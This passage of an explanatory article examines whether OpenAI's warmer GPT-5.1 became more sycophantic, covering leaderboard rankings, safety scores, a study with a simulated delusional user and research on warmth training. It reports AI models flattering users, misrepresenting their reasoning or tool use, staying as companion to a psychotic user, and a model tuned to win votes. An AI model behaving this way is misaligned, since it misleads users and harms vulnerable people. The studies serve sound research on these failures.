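| 27 | gpt-5-chat | GPT-5's chat model |

At high reasoning effort, GPT-5.1 ranked 13 places above GPT-5 and 8 above the newer GPT-5.2. It was already ahead of GPT-5.2 in December, when Salis reported on the news site AIgazine that GPT-5.1 was eighth and GPT-5.2 seventeenth. Without reasoning, GPT-5.2 ranked slightly higher than GPT-5.1.

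OpenAI's own benchmarks showed only small gains from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, so the warmer tone may have helped with voters. The ranking can't confirm this, because OpenAI changed the model's tone, explanations and thinking time at once.

GPT-4o ranked nine places above GPT-5's chat model on LMArena. The version listed there dates from March 2025, a month before the flattering update that OpenAI withdrew. Voters did not know which model they were reading and had no attachment to it, so their votes suggest that the people who missed GPT-4o in August were reacting to more than the loss of a familiar product.

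LMArena's voters never ranked GPT-5.1 Instant, the model whose warmth OpenAI advertised most. Both GPT-5.1 entries in the ranking are the API's version of Thinking, and the changelog has entries for the chat models of GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 but none for Instant. Voters did not judge the presets either, because those were part of ChatGPT and not the API.

GPT-5.1 Thinking was still on the board a year later. On 22 November 2026, Arena had the high-effort version in 79th place.

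### First on a different measure

The research group Epoch AI ranks models by capability using the ECI, an index that combines results from many benchmarks into one score. A model's score depends on getting answers right, regardless of whether people enjoy reading them. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.1 a score of 151, which put it first of 146 models at its release.

With that score, GPT-5.1 tied an OpenAI model from early October for the best result at the time and led Claude Sonnet 4.5 by three points. On 18 November Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which took first place with 153, according to Epoch AI's *Gemini 3 Pro*. By late 2026 GPT-5.1 ranked 70th of 247.

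GPT-5.1's results on individual tests were uneven. It scored 48% on SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual knowledge, against 31% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But on the coding test SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI gives GPT-5.1 68%, three points below Claude, while OpenAI had reported 76.3%. Both figures for GPT-5.1 can be accurate, because scores on this test depend heavily on the software that connects the model to the code.

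GPT-5.1 was close to the top on both measures, but the two diverge for its successor, GPT-5.2. Although OpenAI presented GPT-5.2 as its most capable series for professional work, LMArena's voters ranked it well below GPT-5.1 at high effort. This may be partly because few people bring professional work to a site for comparing chatbots. GPT-5.2 also did worse on some benchmarks. In *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier*, Mowshowitz cites AA-Omniscience, a test that subtracts as much for a wrong guess as it adds for a correct answer. At high effort, GPT-5.1 scored +2% and GPT-5.2 scored −4%.

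### The case against LMArena

In the same post, Mowshowitz referred to "what's left of the LMArena", and others also doubted the site. The best-known dispute came in April 2025, when Meta reached second place with an experimental version of Llama 4 that it had tuned to please human voters. The version that the public could download was different. Critics concluded that a company could gain a high rank by optimizing for votes.

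In a reply that Willison reproduced on his blog, LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customized, and that LMArena was updating its policies to prevent a repeat. In September 2025 it also began to mark a model's score as preliminary if the company had tested the model anonymously on the site before releasing it. The label would stay until enough new votes had come in. That month LMArena also removed votes from users with statistically abnormal voting patterns.

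These measures address hidden versions and bad votes, but do little about the deeper objection that people voting after one quick look may prefer a pleasant answer to a correct one. OpenAI had run into the same problem in April 2025, when users in its A/B tests liked the GPT-4o update that it soon had to withdraw.

### "Code red" and the next versions

LMArena's ranking also became part of a story about OpenAI's decline. On 1 December 2025, soon after Gemini 3 launched, Altman declared a "code red". He told employees to delay plans for ads in ChatGPT and focus on improving the models, according to DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3*.

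SlashGear's *Is OpenAI Falling Behind In The Artificial Intelligence 'Arms Race'?* discussed the question raised in the memo and noted that ChatGPT ranked only eighth on LMArena, while Gemini 3 Pro ranked first. The eighth-place model was GPT-5.1 Thinking at high effort, which is not what most people got when they opened ChatGPT. If the gap was similar to the 31 points of the following March, voters were split almost evenly between the two models.

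GPT-5.2 followed on 11 December. *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) described the release as a response to those concerns. *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (OpenAI, 2025) emphasized spreadsheets, presentations, code and long projects, whereas in November OpenAI had talked about enjoyable conversation.

OpenAI also kept working on how its models converse. It changed GPT-5.2 Instant's tone in January 2026, and an updated chat model dated 10 February then reached fifth place on LMArena with a score of 1478. AIgazine reported that Altman announced the result and noted that it was 40 points above the earlier GPT-5.2. By LMArena's formula, voters would choose the new version over the old one about 56% of the time. The new score was based on about 2,300 votes, few enough that it could move by several points as more came in.

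## Did making it warmer make it more sycophantic?

OpenAI chose the spilled-coffee example to show off GPT-5.1's warmth, and critics used it as evidence of sycophancy. The two replies that OpenAI printed compare as follows:

| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Did people think the user was an idiot? | Most people probably didn't | No |
| Why not? | People overestimate how much others notice | People are busy and barely notice |
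| Praise | The user kept going, which is competent | The user stayed, which is competent, and most people would have crumbled a bit |
| Effect on the user's image | None mentioned | The spill makes the user more likable, and anyone who noticed probably respected them |
| Practical help | Stain removal, a spare top, a joke to make | Take a breath |

Mowshowitz called the praise for staying and the claim about likability "outright problematic glazing". He is mostly right, but part of his criticism also applies to GPT-5. Both models praised the user for carrying on with the meeting, though the user hadn't said whether they did. GPT-5.1 went further by ranking the user above most people and presenting the accident as an advantage. Nothing in the user's message supports either claim, and both are what an embarrassed person would like to hear, so the reply is mildly sycophantic as well as warm.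 A reader of Mowshowitz's post pointed out that doubtful claims make the sound advice beside them harder to trust.

This is still a single low-stakes reply from Thinking, not Instant, so it can't show how often GPT-5.1 flattered people. Users' reports varied. Patrick McKenzie said the model had flattered him throughout a long chat about painting a miniature, while Mowshowitz, whose custom instructions discourage flattery, had no obvious problem with it.

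### The argument over likability

In an essay published on launch day, Simo repeated OpenAI's argument that no single personality could suit everyone. OpenAI's user research found that some people wanted neutral answers, others wanted empathy, and most needed both at different times. She also saw a danger in giving people exactly what they asked for, and OpenAI was still debating how far to go. She wrote that if she could edit her husband's traits, she might be tempted to make him always agree with her, which would be a bad idea because the best people in our lives also challenge us. She wrote that unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT was extremely rare but mattered deeply.

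John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, thought the new default already went too far. In *OpenAI Releases GPT-5.1, Along With Renamed and New Personalities*, he described the "pretend friend" manner as "emotional junk food" that could lead to obsessive use and isolate people from human company. He suspected that OpenAI had toned it down in GPT-5 because it was dangerous for some users, then given in to demand. But he liked being able to choose a personality, used Efficient himself, and called the setting ChatGPT's best new feature of the year.

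Gruber particularly disliked GPT-5.1 Instant's reply to the stressed user, which mentions "everything you've got going on lately". He objected that ChatGPT has no idea what that is. He may be right, but the reply calls the user Ron, so the model presumably had some stored information about him. OpenAI's example doesn't show whether that information included any recent troubles.

Some of Simo's readers worried more about restrictions. One thought of ChatGPT as something like a friend and said it had helped them recover from psychological abuse. They wrote that having it available at 3 a.m. made them more patient with other people, but that OpenAI's safety routing had too often got in the way. They wanted adults to be free to decide how they relate to ChatGPT, though they agreed that a less careful company could prey on vulnerable people. Another reader rejected the comparison with a husband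 because they wanted pushback from humans and consistency from tools.

Gruber and the first reader disagree partly about a factual question, whether a friendly chatbot replaces human contact or makes it easier. Gruber offered no data, and the reader could speak only from personal experience.

### OpenAI's safety scores

OpenAI tested GPT-5.1 for two related problems, using tests it had introduced a few weeks earlier in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The mental-health test covers conversations in which a user shows signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. The emotional-reliance test measures whether replies break OpenAI's rules on unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT. A grading model checks the replies in both tests, and the score is the share that comply.

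The table combines scores from OpenAI's system card addendum for GPT-5.1 with the next version's scores from the *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). Both documents give the same figures for GPT-5.1 on these tests.

| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Instant, August | 0.251 | 0.688 |
| GPT-5 Instant, October | 0.944 | 0.986 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 0.883 | 0.945 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.995 | 0.938 |
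| GPT-5 Thinking | 0.466 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.684 | 0.785 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.915 | 0.955 |

On emotional reliance and mental health, GPT-5.1 Instant looks safer than the August version of GPT-5 Instant but less safe than the October version. Its failure rate (1 minus its score) on emotional reliance was 5.5%, compared with 31.2% for the August version and 1.4% for the October version. That is more than 80% lower than in August but almost four times as high as in October. On mental health, its failure rate was 11.7%, down from 74.9% in August but about double October's 5.6%.

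The October version is the fairer baseline because it is the one GPT-5.1 replaced. OpenAI called the two declines slight, which is reasonable for four to six points. But it did not say how many conversations it tested, so readers can't tell how much of the change might be due to chance.

Neither baseline isolates the effect of warmth. The August version dates from 15 August, the day OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer, and the cards have no score for the colder Instant model launched eight days earlier. The October version had just received training aimed at these problems, so GPT-5.1 Instant may have lost some of that training's benefit for reasons unrelated to its tone.

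OpenAI says GPT-5.2 Instant kept the warmer tone. It failed the mental-health test only 0.5% of the time, but its emotional-reliance score was slightly lower than GPT-5.1's. A warm model could therefore do very well on the mental-health test, though the emotional-reliance test remained harder.

OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so a 5.5% failure rate doesn't measure how often ChatGPT users get harmful replies in ordinary use. The conversations are typically very long, and their earlier turns already contain bad replies from older models, so the tested model has to break an established pattern.

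Scores also depend heavily on the test material. The same August model scored 0.507 on emotional reliance in October's addendum and 0.688 in November's. Scores from different cards are therefore comparable only when a shared model gets the same result in both, as it does in the GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 cards.

### What happened in live use

OpenAI also measured how often undesired replies appeared in A/B tests with real users. Such replies are so rare, and the test groups were so small, that most of these estimates are uncertain:

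| Problem | GPT-5.1 Instant against October's GPT-5 Instant | GPT-5.1 Thinking against GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | Slightly better, low confidence | Slightly better, low confidence |
| Emotional reliance | Worse, low confidence | Better, high confidence |
| Self-harm and suicide | No change, low confidence | Better, low confidence |

The only high-confidence result favors GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 Thinking was warmer by default than GPT-5 Thinking, but in live use it produced fewer replies that risked emotional reliance. It did slightly worse on the hard test conversations. For GPT-5.1 Instant, both measurements of emotional reliance suggested that it did worse than October's version, although it still did better than August's in live use.

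None of these is a test of sycophancy. The mental-health test might catch a model agreeing with a delusion, which would be a severe case, but a model could praise a bad business plan or take the user's side in every quarrel and still pass both tests. OpenAI had an internal measure of sycophancy by August, when it said that making GPT-5 warmer had not increased sycophancy. Neither the GPT-5.1 addendum nor the GPT-5.2 card includes such a result.

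The GPT-5.2 card does include a test for deception, meaning replies that misrepresent the model's reasoning or actions. OpenAI found deception in 7.7% of GPT-5.1 Thinking's live traffic and 1.6% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's. OpenAI described GPT-5.2's rate as only slightly lower than GPT-5's, which implies that GPT-5.1's rate was considerably higher than GPT-5's. Deception here includes made-up citations, false claims about using tools, and answers that sound more confident than the model's reasoning justifies. The last of these resembles the unfounded certainty of the coffee reply, but the test does not count flattery or agreement.

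### An independent test with a delusional user

*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including both GPT-5.1 models, in November and December 2025. Each model received the same 30 messages, one for each simulated day, from a fictional user who is stressed, isolated and short of sleep. He starts by asking about online tracking, comes to suspect that technology is manipulating him and his friends, and gradually becomes psychotic, with delusions that include the chatbot.

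Four trained psychology students rated how each model understood the situation, from naively engaging with the user's ideas to consistently treating them as signs of a clinical problem. The researchers also recorded every day on which a model advised the user to stop or limit talking to it or to chatbots in general. These are five of the results:

| Model | First recognized a clinical problem | Recognized it consistently | Days advising a break from the chatbot |
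|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Day 5 | Day 10 | 23 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | Day 7 | Day 21 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | Day 14 | Day 24 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | Day 22 | Day 25 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Never | Never | 0 |

GPT-5.1 Instant recognized the problem 15 days earlier than GPT-4o, the model whose warmth OpenAI was trying to recover. That counts against OpenAI having simply brought back GPT-4o's faults. But neither GPT-5.1 model ever suggested that the user step away, even after recognizing that he was ill. They kept presenting themselves as his helper, and averaged 2.45 and 2.71 out of 3 for emotional support on the days when they consistently recognized the problem. The raters agreed poorly on these scores, so they are rough.

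Sterna and colleagues call this pattern recognition without safeguarding. They argue that a chatbot already part of a user's delusion can undermine its own warnings by remaining his companion. However, staying in the conversation is a different fault from agreeing with the user, and leaving can also be a mistake. They criticized Claude Haiku 4.5 for telling the user to disengage on day 3, when his experiences were still ambiguous.

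Each model had only one conversation, and the user's messages did not change in response to its replies. The study did not include GPT-5, so it can't show whether the update made ChatGPT better or worse.

### Training models to be warm

Evidence that warmth can cause sycophancy comes from experiments on other models. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher) changed the warmth of five models, including GPT-4o, and measured the effect on their answers. The final version appeared in Nature in April 2026.

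The researchers told GPT-4o to make 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations warmer without changing their meaning or facts. They then fine-tuned the five models on the rewritten replies and tested them on trivia, medical questions, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

Warmth training raised error rates by 7.4 percentage points on average. The gap between the warm models and the originals grew to 11 points when users stated a mistaken belief along with their question, and to 12.1 when they also expressed emotion. Sadness had the largest effect of any single emotion or circumstance tested.

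Fine-tuning can damage a model in other ways, so the researchers tested for this. The warm models did about as well as the originals on general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model did worse on general knowledge. They also refused harmful requests about as often. The researchers then trained three of the models on cold versions of the same replies. Those models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the originals', so fine-tuning alone could not explain the damage. Using a system prompt to ask models to be warm had smaller and less consistent effects.

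This is good evidence that one way of making a model warmer also makes it more sycophantic. Ibrahim and colleagues don't claim that every method does, and it is less clear how far the result applies to GPT-5.1. The study's version of warmth included validating language, which is already close to agreement. The study also trained models only to imitate warm replies, whereas OpenAI also uses reward signals for correctness, which could counteract the effect.

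*Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai, 2026) tested the link another way, by giving 13 small open models 275 characters each, some more agreeable than others. Each model was then asked to agree with opinions on 33 topics. In nine models, the more agreeable characters agreed with users more often, with correlations as high as 0.87. The other four, including the largest, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, showed no link or a reversed one.

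Most models were less sycophantic when playing a character than in their default state. Llama 3.1 8B agreed 36% of the time by default but averaged 5% across the characters. The link between agreeableness and sycophancy comes partly from the study's definition of agreeableness, which includes avoiding conflict. The study also counted agreement with opinions as sycophancy, though such agreement isn't always a mistake.

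### Whether people reward sycophancy

The more people prefer sycophantic answers, the more training on user feedback encourages sycophancy. The evidence suggests that people have a modest preference for such answers, which varies with the setting.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) examined votes from LMArena. The winning answer was more agreeable than the losing one in 28.4% of cases and less agreeable in 19.8%, a gap of 8.6 points. Much of this preference was for agreeing with users who were right, but the gap grew to 23.4 points when a user made a wrong claim about a moral or personal matter. In another dataset, annotators from five countries slightly preferred the less agreeable answer in such cases.

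Automated judges used in training can also make a model more sycophantic. The Meta researchers trained a small Llama model with judges that emphasized values such as empathy and supportiveness, and compared it with versions whose judges played those values down. Emphasizing them raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 points. The researchers had chosen these values because they were likely to have this effect. Emphasizing values picked at random sometimes raised inappropriate agreement and sometimes lowered it.

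Personal information had a larger effect. Placing a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points on average across 14 models. This is a reason for caution about replies like the one to Ron, because some of their warmth comes from what ChatGPT has stored about the user.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini, a later OpenAI model, four personalities and had 200 people each discuss policy questions with one of them and then rate it. In separate tests, simulated users repeatedly challenged the model's factual answers. The version told to put accuracy first ended with 81.9% of its answers correct, compared with 59.6% for the default and 8.7% for the most sycophantic version.

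People nevertheless rated the accuracy-first version lower than all the others for respect and satisfaction. Its average rating for respect was 3.66 out of 5, compared with 4.47 for the most sycophantic version. But neither sycophantic version was rated detectably higher than the default. Naveed and Fain did not vary tone and agreement separately, so people may have disliked the accuracy-first version's tone more than its disagreement.

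### Separating warmth from sycophancy

Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tried to separate warmth from sycophancy in *FIGS* by scoring them independently. Their benchmark has 500 scenarios in which a simulated user puts pressure on a model over five messages. In one example, a frustrated team lead wants the model to agree that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. A good reply acknowledges the frustration but says that a missed deadline doesn't prove intent. A reply can fail by giving in to the user, by ignoring or distorting the user's feelings, or by doing both.

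The researchers tested eight models from 2026, all newer than GPT-5.1. With an ordinary prompt, the models gave in to users in 26% to 64% of the sycophancy scenarios. Prompting them to prioritize accuracy made them give in far less often, but it made every model worse at responding to feelings. The sycophancy rate of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra fell from 27.4% to 3.1%, while its rate of failing to respond properly to feelings rose from 0.9% to 15.5%.

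A third prompt told models to hold their position and acknowledge what the user had shared. It cut sycophancy by roughly half or more in the four models the researchers tried, without making them colder. GPT-6 Astra's sycophancy rate fell to 8.2%. The accuracy prompt still reduced sycophancy more, so some conflict between the two aims remained. Pulipaka and colleagues tuned the third prompt to their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere.

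Claude Opus 4.5's behavior in the delusion study is consistent with this. It scored 2.40 for emotional support, close to GPT-5.1 Instant's 2.45, but advised the user to take a break from the chatbot on 23 of the 30 days.
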